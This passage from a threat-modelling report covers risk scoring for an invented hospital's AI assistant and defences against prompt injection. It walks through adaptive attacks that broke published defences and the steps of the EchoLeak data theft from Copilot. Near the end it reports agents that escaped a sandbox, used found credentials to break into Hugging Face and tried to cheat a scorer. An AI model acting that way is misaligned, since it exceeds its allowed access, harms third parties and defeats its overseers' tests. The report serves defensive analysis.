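An attacker who learns from failed attempts will do better than that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. Many researchers had tested their defences with a fixed set of old attacks, or with general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

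Nasr and colleagues chose a method to suit each defence and refined their attacks based on the results. They used automated search, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from scores for its attempts) and a public contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One of the 12 defences repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Another marks which text the model should trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Repeating the user's request did not stop one attack that presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

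The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so a defence that failed may still deter a casual attacker. They didn't test controls such as permission checks or disk encryption. Their results show that a low success rate against old attacks is poor evidence that a defence works. The researchers point out that defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference have failed in the same way.

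Monitoring rules have a similar weakness. According to *AI Data Security*, sudden changes in a model's performance suggest an attack, while gradual ones suggest that the world has changed since training. This rule is reasonable for a first diagnosis, but an attacker who knows it can add false records slowly so that the damage looks like ordinary change.

An analyst should therefore rate a control against someone who knows it is there and can keep trying. The rating should be "high" if the control holds whatever the attacker writes, as a permission check does, or if skilled people have tried hard to break it and failed. It should be "medium" if there is a known way around the control but the control still makes the attack considerably harder or less rewarding. It should be "low" if the control hinders only part of the attack, or only attackers who give up easily. If the only evidence is a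 test with old attacks, the rating should be no higher than "low" until somebody runs a better test.

### Five controls for the hospital

The table gives the invented hospital's ratings for five controls against the vectors from step 2. A dash means the control makes no useful difference.

| Control | V1: stolen credentials | V2: queries to the model | V3: copied checkpoint | V4: letters read in logs | V5: hidden instruction | Drawbacks |
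|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: multifactor authentication with short-lived credentials | High | Low | Medium | – | – | Low |
| C2: removal of identifiers and duplicates before training | Low | Medium | Medium | – | – | Medium |
| C3: differentially private fine-tuning | – | High | Medium | – | – | High |
| C4: per-patient access check at the index | – | – | – | – | High | Low |
| C5: log redaction and deletion | – | Low | – | Medium | – | Medium |

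For C1, the hospital gives its engineers and doctors physical security keys. A thief can trick someone into reading out a code from a phone, but a security key responds only to the genuine login page. C1 therefore rates high on V1, since a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. It rates only medium on V3 because it stops an outsider who uses an engineer's account but not the engineer. On V2, C1 keeps out strangers with a doctor's password but not a dishonest doctor, who can log in as usual. Nor does it stop the support worker in V4, who also has a valid login, or the hidden instruction in V5, which acts after a doctor has logged in.

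C2 removes identifiers from the training set but not from the index, because the assistant has to know which patient a retrieved letter is about. It reduces what V2 can extract, because a model can't repeat a name that wasn't in its training data. The rating is medium because the software misses thousands of identifiers and some patients are recognisable from their stories. The same applies to V3, provided that the hospital destroys checkpoints from before the cleaning. The rating against V1 is low because the export store also holds the raw copy. Most of the drawbacks come from staff having to check samples of the cleaned letters by hand.

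For C3, the engineers treat all of a patient's letters as one record and aim for ε = 8. V2 depends on getting the model to repeat whole passages, which are hard to guess, and the formula limits this however cleverly the attacker words his questions. A thief with a checkpoint can instead list ten possible diagnoses for a patient he knows and compare the exact probability that the model gives each one. At ε = 8 the formula doesn't rule out that he learns the diagnosis this way, so V3 gets a medium. C3 needs specialist engineers and more computing, and it makes the drafts somewhat worse, probably most of all in letters about rare conditions.

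C4 fixes the design flaw behind V5. The search service takes the patient's identity from the record that the doctor has open, never from the model's request, and returns only that patient's letters. A hidden instruction may still cause the model to request another patient's letters, but the service won't return them. C4 is rated high because the check runs in ordinary software outside the model, where the wording of an attack has no effect. Related research designs for AI agents track where information comes from and restrict where it may go. C4 does nothing about V2, which doesn't go through the index. C4 is cheap, but the hospital will need an exception for cases such as a mother and her newborn.

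C5 redacts names and record numbers in the logs and deletes the text after thirty days. A support worker who searches for his neighbour's name will usually find nothing, but he may still find her if he knows the date of her operation, so C5 rates medium against V4. It rates low against V2 because it removes some of the letter openings that would help an attacker, who can still get openings elsewhere or guess them. A thief with a checkpoint can keep guessing, so C5 makes no useful difference to V3. The hospital wants doctors' corrections for retraining, so the engineers have to move them to the export store, where C1 and C2 apply, before the thirty days are up.

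## Scoring the options and testing the ranking

In step 4, the invented hospital turns its ratings into points and multiplies them, as Souppaya and Scarfone did for the laptop. So far, each control has a one-word rating for its drawbacks as a whole, but for scoring, the hospital must rate each of the five drawbacks in the table separately. A mild drawback gets 3 points, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 1, so the five add up to between 5 and 15.

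| Control | Buying | Running | Functionality | Usability | Performance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: multifactor authentication | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| C2: removal of identifiers and duplicates | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| C3: differentially private fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| C4: per-patient access check | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| C5: log redaction and deletion | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

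C1 and C2 both score 12, although the analyst earlier rated C1's drawbacks low and C2's medium. C2 has one serious drawback, the staff time needed to check cleaned letters by hand, but three mild ratings offset it in the total. A hospital that is short of staff might reject C2 for that drawback alone.

The analyst then multiplies each sum by 3 for high effectiveness, 2 for medium or 1 for low.

| Control | V1: stolen credentials | V2: queries to the model | V3: copied checkpoint | V4: letters read in logs | V5: hidden instruction | Total |
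|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 36 | 12 | 24 | – | – | 72 |
| C2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | – | – | 60 |
| C3 | – | 24 | 16 | – | – | 40 |
| C4 | – | – | – | – | 42 | 42 |
| C5 | – | 12 | – | 24 | – | 36 |

If the hospital could afford only two controls and chose them by total score, it would buy C1 and C2. That would leave V4 and V5 undefended, even though C4 stops V5 and has the mildest drawbacks of the five controls. C4 ranks third only because it works against a single vector.

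C2 and C3 tie on V2, for opposite reasons. C2 is moderately effective and has fairly mild drawbacks (12 × 2), while C3 is very effective and has serious ones (8 × 3). The tie suggests that the hospital should be indifferent between them, but it depends entirely on the choice of 1, 2 and 3 as the points for effectiveness. If a "high" is worth 5 points instead of 3, C3 rises to 40 and C2 stays at 24. If the three ratings are worth 2, 3 and 4 points, C2 wins by 36 to 32. In general, C3 wins when

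8h > 12m, or h ÷ m > 1.5

where h and m are the points for high and medium. With 3 and 2, the ratio is exactly 1.5. Nobody at the hospital ever judged that a highly effective control is one and a half times as effective as a moderately effective one. They judged only that it is more effective.

### Why multiplying ratings is risky

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks values but doesn't measure the distances between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale. Multiplication requires a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, on which zero means "none" and 4 means twice as much as 2. Replacing "high" with 3 doesn't turn an ordinal scale into a ratio scale.

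Krisper lists several sets of numbers that analysts assign to the same labels. Some start at 1, some start at 0, and others double at each level. All of them preserve the order, so none is more correct than the rest. If the hospital's drawback points ran from 0 to 2 instead of 1 to 3, each control's sum would fall by 5. The sums would then be 7 for C2 and 3 for C3, so their scores on V2 would be 14 and 9 instead of a tie.

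Most of the published criticism concerns risk matrices, tables that combine a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher one.

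Krisper retells an example from Cox about fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the first gets the lowest rating for severity. The matrix therefore ranks the first leak as a medium risk and the second as high. The weekly amount from the first leak is

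1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

This is more than five times as much as the second leak spills.

NIST's laptop example uses the same kind of arithmetic as a risk matrix, though it isn't one. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) covers a similar criticism of scoring methods that add up weighted points, made by Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement.

Cox's results also give analysts a reason not to use a matrix for the weights if they repair NIST's formula, as suggested earlier, by weighting each vector by its likelihood and impact. He found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent events do little harm and rare ones do a lot. The hospital's vectors partly fit this pattern, since searches of the logs (V4) could be frequent but do little harm, while a theft of all the letters (V1) would be rare. Rough estimates in ordinary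 units, such as incidents per year and letters per incident, would be safer.

Critics of risk matrices disagree about whether to keep using them. Krisper would replace them with fully quantitative methods, while Cox concluded that people should use them cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. People who run risk workshops also defend matrices because they get a group talking and give its decisions some consistency. That justifies using scores to start a discussion, but not to settle a close choice such as the one between C2 and C3. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes information for professionals, advises spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more on whether the critical controls are reliable. In the hospital, an engineer could test C4 in an afternoon by trying to make the assistant fetch the wrong patient's letter.

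### Finding out which results are stable

A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time to see whether the ranking changes. The simplest test here is to recalculate the controls' totals with different point values for effectiveness.

| Points for low, medium and high | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 72 | 60 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 96 | 60 | 56 | 70 | 36 |
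| 2, 3, 4 | 108 | 96 | 56 | 56 | 60 |

C1 comes first in every row. With the drawback sums fixed, it beats C2, C3 and C5 under any set of positive points that keeps the ratings in the same order. C4 could overtake it only if a high were worth more than six times a low and a medium combined. The hospital can therefore give some weight to C1's lead. C4's rank is too unstable to be given any weight, since it is third in the first row, second in the next and joint last in the bottom one.

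The ratings need testing too. If C1 were only moderately effective against stolen credentials, its total would fall to 60 and it would tie with C2. C1's current rating is fairly well supported, because it is based partly on measurements of real business accounts. C2's medium rating on V2 is more doubtful. If it should be low, C2 would score 12 on V2 and C3 would be clearly better. The engineers could settle this by training a trial model on cleaned letters and running an extraction test on it.

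Until they have done so, the analyst can report a range. If C2's effectiveness on V2 is between low and medium, and C3's is between medium and high, their scores are 12 to 24 and 16 to 24. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the analyst should report that the scores don't show which control is better.

A threshold avoids the multiplication. Suppose the hospital requires at least one control rated medium or better for every vector. Only C1 qualifies for V1, only C5 for V4 and only C4 for V5, so the hospital needs all three. C1 also covers V3, and the hospital can choose either C2 or C3 for V2. This rule uses only the order of the ratings, and it requires C5 even though C5 has the lowest total under NIST's points.

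Thresholds have a weakness too, because a single borderline rating can decide the result. Krisper gives an example from car safety, where lowering one borderline rating can move a product down a safety class and halve the effort needed to develop it. The hospital should therefore check most carefully the ratings that only just pass, such as C5's medium on V4.

### Controls that overlap

If the hospital adopted both C2 and C3, adding their scores on V2 would give 48, as though the second control were worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that C2 stops 50% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed and C3 stops 90%. (Both figures are invented.) If the two controls fail independently, the formula for combined effectiveness used by Léveillé and Jaskolka gives

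1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.9) = 0.95

The value of each control depends on which other controls the hospital already has. Adding C3 to C2 raises protection from 50% to 95%, but adding C2 to C3 raises it only from 90% to 95%.

A three-level scale can hide such an improvement. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, people commonly use matrices to rate a risk again after adding a control, to demonstrate that the control works. V2's protection would be "high" both before and after the hospital added C2 alongside C3, so the second rating would show no benefit.

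C1 and C2 also tie on V3, with 24 points each, but they work well together because C1 keeps outsiders away from the checkpoint and C2 reduces what an engineer could learn from a copy. Comparing whole sets of controls shows this, and with only five controls it can be done by hand. Under the medium-or-better rule, the choice is between adding C2 or C3 to C1, C4 and C5. Adding C3 would protect better against V2, but the assistant's drafts would be worse.

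### Estimating losses in money

*QuantTM* (Von der Assen, Franco and colleagues, 2024) argues for estimating threats in money, because a manager may not know what to do with a score of 24 but can compare a likely loss with the price of a control. Its review of existing threat modelling methods and tools found that most either don't rank threats or use scores that can't support statements such as "twice as serious".

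Two of these researchers also helped develop ThreatFinderAI, a tool for threat modelling of AI systems that starts from assets. Its last step simulates the losses that might still occur once the controls are in place. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) explains that an expert first gives a lower and an upper estimate for the loss from one incident, with a level of confidence in that range. The expert does the same for the number of incidents.

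The tool represents the loss per incident with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Losses can then never be negative, and a few can be very large. For the number of incidents, the tool uses a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k incidents as

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where λ is the average number of incidents and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The tool draws 100,000 values from each distribution and combines them into a distribution of total losses. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. The user sees three figures: an "optimistic" one that 20% of the simulated totals stay below, an "expected" one at 50% and a "pessimistic" one at 80%. The expected figure is therefore a median, not an average.

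Von der Assen's team tried the tool at a Swiss legal advisory company whose work resembles the hospital's. Its advisers often write letters of objection, for which an assistant fills in a template with details from the customer database. The company wanted to know whether a language model run by an outside provider could do this.

The company chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the objective. It considered integrity less critical because an adviser would check every letter, and availability less critical because staff could still write letters by hand. An architect drew the planned system. The tool identified ten assets in the drawing and suggested six confidentiality threats to the customer data. The company excluded threats to model development, since it wouldn't train on the data, and theft from the database, since that risk already existed. The remaining threats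 were leaks through the prompts and sensitive material in the output. The company planned to anonymise prompts automatically, log the inputs and outputs, and review each letter.

Two risks would remain. The anonymisation could fail, which might bring a fine and drive customers away, or a letter could contain copyrighted text from the commercial service that supplies the case files. The table shows the loss estimates and two of the three simulated figures, in Swiss francs. Multiplying the midpoints together, and likewise the upper estimates, gives a simple check by hand.

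| Loss | Incidents in ten years | Loss per incident | Midpoints multiplied | Simulated "expected" | Upper estimates multiplied | Simulated "pessimistic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 55,000 | 139,647 | 200,000 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 750,000 | 1,822,151 | 2,500,000 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 125,000 | 292,027 | 300,000 | 582,141 |

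For lost customers, multiplying the midpoints of 2.5 incidents and 300,000 francs gives 750,000 francs. The simulated figure is 2.4 times as high, and the other two scenarios show similar gaps. All three pessimistic figures are also higher than the product of the upper estimates, although a fifth of the simulated totals are higher still.

Fitting a log-normal distribution in the usual way widens the gap, despite the distribution's long tail. If 90% of the losses per incident lie between 100,000 and 500,000 francs, and the rest are split equally above and below that range, the average loss is about 252,000 francs, below the midpoint of 300,000. Reaching 1.8 million francs would then take about seven incidents, but the experts expected at most five.

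The legal dispute gives clearer evidence of the λ used in the simulation. If λ were the midpoint, 0.5, the chance of no dispute would be e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and the median loss would be zero. The reported median is 292,027, so at least for this scenario, the simulation must have assumed more incidents, with λ above 0.69, the value at which the chance of no dispute is half.

Von der Assen's team doesn't explain how the tool gets λ, the single rate that a Poisson distribution needs, from a range and a confidence level. Users of pycrq, a software library for cyber risk calculations, enter that rate directly. The team also doesn't explain exactly how the tool fits the log-normal curve, or whether each simulated incident gets its own loss. *ThreatFinderAI*, by Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues, works through another example, with one to three incidents costing $10,000 to $100,000 each,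 but leaves the same points open. The tool's source code is public, so a programmer could find the answers there.

The time period is also unclear. The researchers call the results an "annualized loss expectation", but the experts gave their estimates for ten years. If the 1.8 million francs is an annual figure, the company would lose about 18 million in a decade, 24 times the product of the midpoints. If it covers ten years, the annual loss is about 182,000 francs. The second reading fits the inputs much better, but the paper doesn't confirm it. An owner deciding whether to buy insurance would need to know which reading is right.

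The order of the three losses is more reliable than the amounts. Lost customers come first, the legal dispute second and the fine third in both the simulation and the check by hand. The researchers concluded that losing customers could be a strategic risk, and suggested letting customers choose between a partly automated service and a more expensive one done entirely by experts. That advice doesn't depend on whether the figure is 750,000 or 1.8 million. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because there is so little data on AI risks.

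### When a ranking is enough

A qualitative ranking is enough if the decision stays the same under every reasonable set of ratings. The hospital doesn't need a simulation to adopt C4, which is cheap and is its only control against V5. Numbers are more useful for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as buying insurance, and they are most trustworthy where somebody has counted similar events. The hospital could count how often support staff search the logs for patients who have no open support request, but it has no comparable record of people extracting letters from models.

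Without such data, a simulation can make a guess look like a measurement. With 100,000 draws, random variation shifts the share of totals below a given amount by only about 0.16 percentage points. The result therefore hardly changes when the analyst reruns the simulation, but this stability does not show whether the experts' ranges were right. The analyst would more honestly report a figure such as 139,647 francs as "somewhere around 100,000 or 200,000".

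Security practitioners also have objections. The review of earlier work by von der Assen and colleagues cites the view that detailed quantification is unrealistic because most practitioners rely on simple yearly figures. Larger teams can still quantify in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which concerns harm done with the help of AI, describes how to express several experts' uncertainty as distributions and combine them by simulation. A related study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. The hospital could do the same on a small scale, since the estimate that adds the most uncertainty is usually the one most worth improving.

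A break-even calculation is often enough for a close choice. Suppose that C3 costs the hospital $100,000 a year more than C2, and that a successful extraction of letters would cost $2 million. As before, C2 stops 50% of successful attacks and C3 stops 90%. (All these figures are invented.) If p is the yearly chance of a successful attack with neither control in place, C3 pays for its extra cost when

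p × (0.9 − 0.5) × $2,000,000 > $100,000, or p > 12.5%

The hospital only has to judge whether p is more or less than one in eight. The invented estimate for V2 was 7.4% a year overall, which favours C2. It rose to 20%, which favours C3, if an attacker already had letter openings from leaked logs. The choice between these two training controls therefore depends partly on how well the hospital protects its logs.

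## AI agents and instructions hidden in data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. Software gives the model a list of tools, such as a search service or an e-mail account. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. These steps repeat until the model gives a final answer. The assistant in the invented hospital is a simple agent, because its model can use the search service to retrieve letters.

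Step 1 of the NIST draft's method is harder to apply to a system with an AI agent, because someone who can only write to the system can gain a way to read from it. For a confidentiality model, the analyst lists everyone and everything that can read the data. A person who can only send the hospital a document would not be on that list. But if the assistant's model reads the document and can also read patients' letters, the sender may be able to get letters out by hiding instructions in the document.

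### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins, but models don't reliably treat the marks as boundaries, so any text in the sequence can change what the model does. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model is meant to treat as data, and the model follows them. The injection is "indirect" if the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result instead of the user's own message.

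*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the command's structure before adding the user's input, so the database never interprets the input as a command. This works because database languages have a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

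Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the risk. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which indirect injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with a hundred would have been about 99% (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts well, though most did not.

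### EchoLeak, segment by segment

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal confidential data from it by sending the employee one e-mail. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the attack from public documents but does not reproduce it. In the NIST draft's terms, the attack has five vectors.

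| Vector | Source | Content | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | An outsider's e-mail account | A plain-text e-mail worded as a business request | The company's mail system |
| E2 | The employee's mailbox | The same e-mail | Copilot's retrieval software and its filter for injected instructions |
| E3 | The text assembled for the model | The e-mail's instructions, next to confidential material | The language model |
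| E4 | The model's answer | An image link with confidential details in its web address | Copilot's link filter and the chat window |
| E5 | The chat window | A request for that image | A Microsoft Teams service that fetches it from the attacker's server |

Each vector got past a defence. The e-mail had no malicious attachment, and it addressed its instructions to the human recipient, so the injection filter didn't recognise them. Copilot's link filter removed links written in the usual form, but not those that gave the web address separately at the end of the text. The chat window automatically loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the e-mail, without clicking on anything.

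In the NIST draft's example of a malicious attachment, the same file passes through all five vectors. In EchoLeak, the content changes at E3, where the model takes in an e-mail and outputs a web address containing company secrets. A filter that searched for copies of the e-mail would therefore have found nothing at E4 or E5.

Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict list of approved image sites would stop the leak, but that marking outside text in the prompt would not be enough by itself. They didn't test either measure. Microsoft's own list shows that a strict list has to leave out any service that fetches pages from elsewhere.

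Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack can work on a widely used product, but it can't be used to estimate how often attackers try.

### Adding the agent's own data to the map

An analyst can adapt the data-centric map by asking who can write to each piece of text the model reads, even if the main objective is confidentiality. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues identify the capability behind prompt injection as "contribute", the power to add data without reading the rest. In one of their examples, an attacker controls a tool's description but can't see the user's request. The attacker's words can still redirect the model because the software joins the description and the request before the model reads them.

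The managers of the invented hospital now want the assistant to also book follow-up appointments, e-mail signed letters to family doctors, keep notes between requests, and pass drafts to a second agent that checks doses. The map then needs five more rows, each with an integrity objective.

| Data | Who can write to it | What a false entry could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does | The tool's supplier, engineers who install updates | The model copies every letter to an extra address |
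| Tool results | Anyone whose text a tool returns, including patients who reply to an appointment e-mail | The model books the wrong clinic or searches for another patient |
| Agent memory | The model, based on anything it has read | An instruction from one patient's letter affects drafts for others |
| Credentials and their permissions | Administrators, programs that issue keys | The assistant can open records that the doctor can't |
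| Messages between agents | Every agent that can use the channel | The second agent treats an injected instruction as part of its task |

Credentials need confidentiality as well, since anyone who copies one can use it. Memory is derived data, and analysts can easily miss it because nobody at the hospital writes it directly. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) warns that persistent memory can carry an attacker's changes from one session to the next. Even if an engineer finds and deletes the letter with the hidden instruction, a note in memory based on that letter may still influence the assistant.

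### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide what software may do with it. One label records how far the data can be trusted, and another records who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind.

For example, say that Dr Hall and Dr Lind may read one hospital patient's letters, and Dr Lind and Dr Moss may read another's. A draft based on both has the readers

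{Hall, Lind} ∩ {Lind, Moss} = {Lind}

If Dr Hall asked for the draft, the software would not show it to her. Trust works in the opposite way, because anyone who could have written either part is a possible writer of the combined text. One untrusted source therefore makes the whole text untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this approach to agents through two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if everything that influenced the choice is trusted. It may send information only to people allowed to read it. Ordinary software checks both rules before each tool call, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording an instruction.

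Applied simply, these rules would make an agent almost useless, because everything the model produced after reading one untrusted e-mail would be untrusted too. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in named variables and shows the planning model only the names. If a user asks for a summary of three e-mails to be sent to a colleague, the planning model passes the variable holding the e-mails to a separate model that has no tools, then passes the summary, also by name, to the messaging tool. An instruction hidden in an e-mail can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change who receives it.

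Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains, such as "if there is a request for a meeting, add it to my calendar". For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also separates a planning model from one that reads untrusted text. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before every tool call.

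### What the protection costs

Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) tasks, some of which contain injected instructions. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, after checking the results by hand. They counted 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off and none with them on. The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

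| Environment | Unprotected agent | Same agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also has to obey the rules. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. Part of this gap comes from the model's mistakes in handling variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models might do better still. The rest of the gap comes from tasks that the rules are meant to block, such as reading a file and paying whatever bill it contains.

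CaMeL's loss in task completion looks smaller. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the results, it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. The researchers tested CaMeL with a different model from those used for FIDES, so the figures don't show which design is better.

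The zero result for FIDES also depends on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A hospital doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear, and a wrong label can let an attack through. A data-centric map can help people assign the labels because it records where data comes from.

Both designs control actions, so they don't prevent an injected instruction from producing a misleading summary that a person then believes. They can also leak information through the agent's actions. If the hospital's assistant books a cancer clinic after reading a letter, somebody who sees the booking learns the likely diagnosis without reading the letter. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind.

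### Work since then

Much of the 2026 research concerns how strict the rules should be and whether they still work against attackers who know them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* presents FLOWSEAL, another information-flow system for agents, and discusses related work that measures how much information escapes instead of treating every leak as equal. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes permissive rules that let an agent work with untrusted data and block only certain dangerous actions. Such rules should keep an agent more useful, but every exception needs checking. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) argues that reviewers should concentrate on the places where a system relaxes its guarantee.

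Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers had tested these systems mostly against fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences had looked strong because they were tested the same way, until Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues adapted an attack to Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against permission rules but doesn't track where the data came from. On a small open-weight model, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

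This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The adapted attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step, which may have made the model less likely to carry it out. Narisetty's team works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this type, and describes the work as preliminary. CaMeL and FIDES still need a similar test with stronger attacks.

### V5 with labels

In V5, a doctor at the invented hospital has pasted an outside document into a patient's letter, and the document contains an instruction to look up another patient. The hospital would naturally label its doctors' letters as trusted, which would make the instruction trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues describe the same weakness in agents that trust whatever the user types, since a user can paste in somebody else's text. The hospital should therefore label the text of all retrieved letters as untrusted.

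This limits the original assistant very little. The software allows the first search because the model hasn't read any letters yet. After that, the model can write a draft but can't choose a different patient to search for. The per-patient access check (C4) has much the same effect and is simpler to build, so the hospital doesn't need full information-flow control for V5 alone.

Full control becomes more useful once the assistant can send e-mail. An attacker could hide an instruction to send the current patient's letter to a stranger, and C4 would allow the search because it is for the right patient. With labels, the hospital can require the recipient's address to come from the record system while letting the message contain untrusted text. Staff could also approve each unusual address by hand, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

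### Harm without an attack on the chosen data

An agent can do damage without revealing, changing or withholding the data of interest. The hospital's extended assistant might follow an injected instruction to book hundreds of unnecessary appointments, so that patients would wait months for a clinic even though every letter was safe. The analyst could add the appointment list to the data of interest, but another injected instruction might make the assistant run up a large computing bill. An analyst who keeps adding data for each possible action is modelling what the system does, which is where process-based methods such as MAESTRO and ASTRIDE start when applied to agents.

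A data-centric model also tends to rest on the assumption that threats come from people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests measured hacking skill. Each agent worked inside an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access, where it had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. But the agents could reach an internal service for installing software, and they used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet. They then looked for answers on other companies' systems and used login details they had found exposed online.

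Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board. They found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says this was pointless because its version of the program didn't contain the check they were trying to get past.

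There is better evidence about the break-in than about its origins. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the full report that Greenblatt summarises, on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But by OpenAI's account, the first message had appeared on 12 May.

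Some ordinary questions about data would probably have exposed parts of the risk, though they are easier to choose in hindsight. An analyst who treated the test answers as the data of interest and asked where else someone could find them would have reached the public code from which the agents worked out answers. Asking where one agent could write and another could read would have pointed to the software service, as would listing everything inside the test environment that could connect to the internet. Asking about credentials would have helped less, because the exposed Hugging Face logins were outside OpenAI's systems and would not have been on its map.

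Asking questions about data would not have shown why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI blames training that had rewarded cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt one another's goals. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A map of data does not show that a task may be impossible. A threat model of OpenAI's own data would also have left out the victim, since the stolen datasets belonged to another company.

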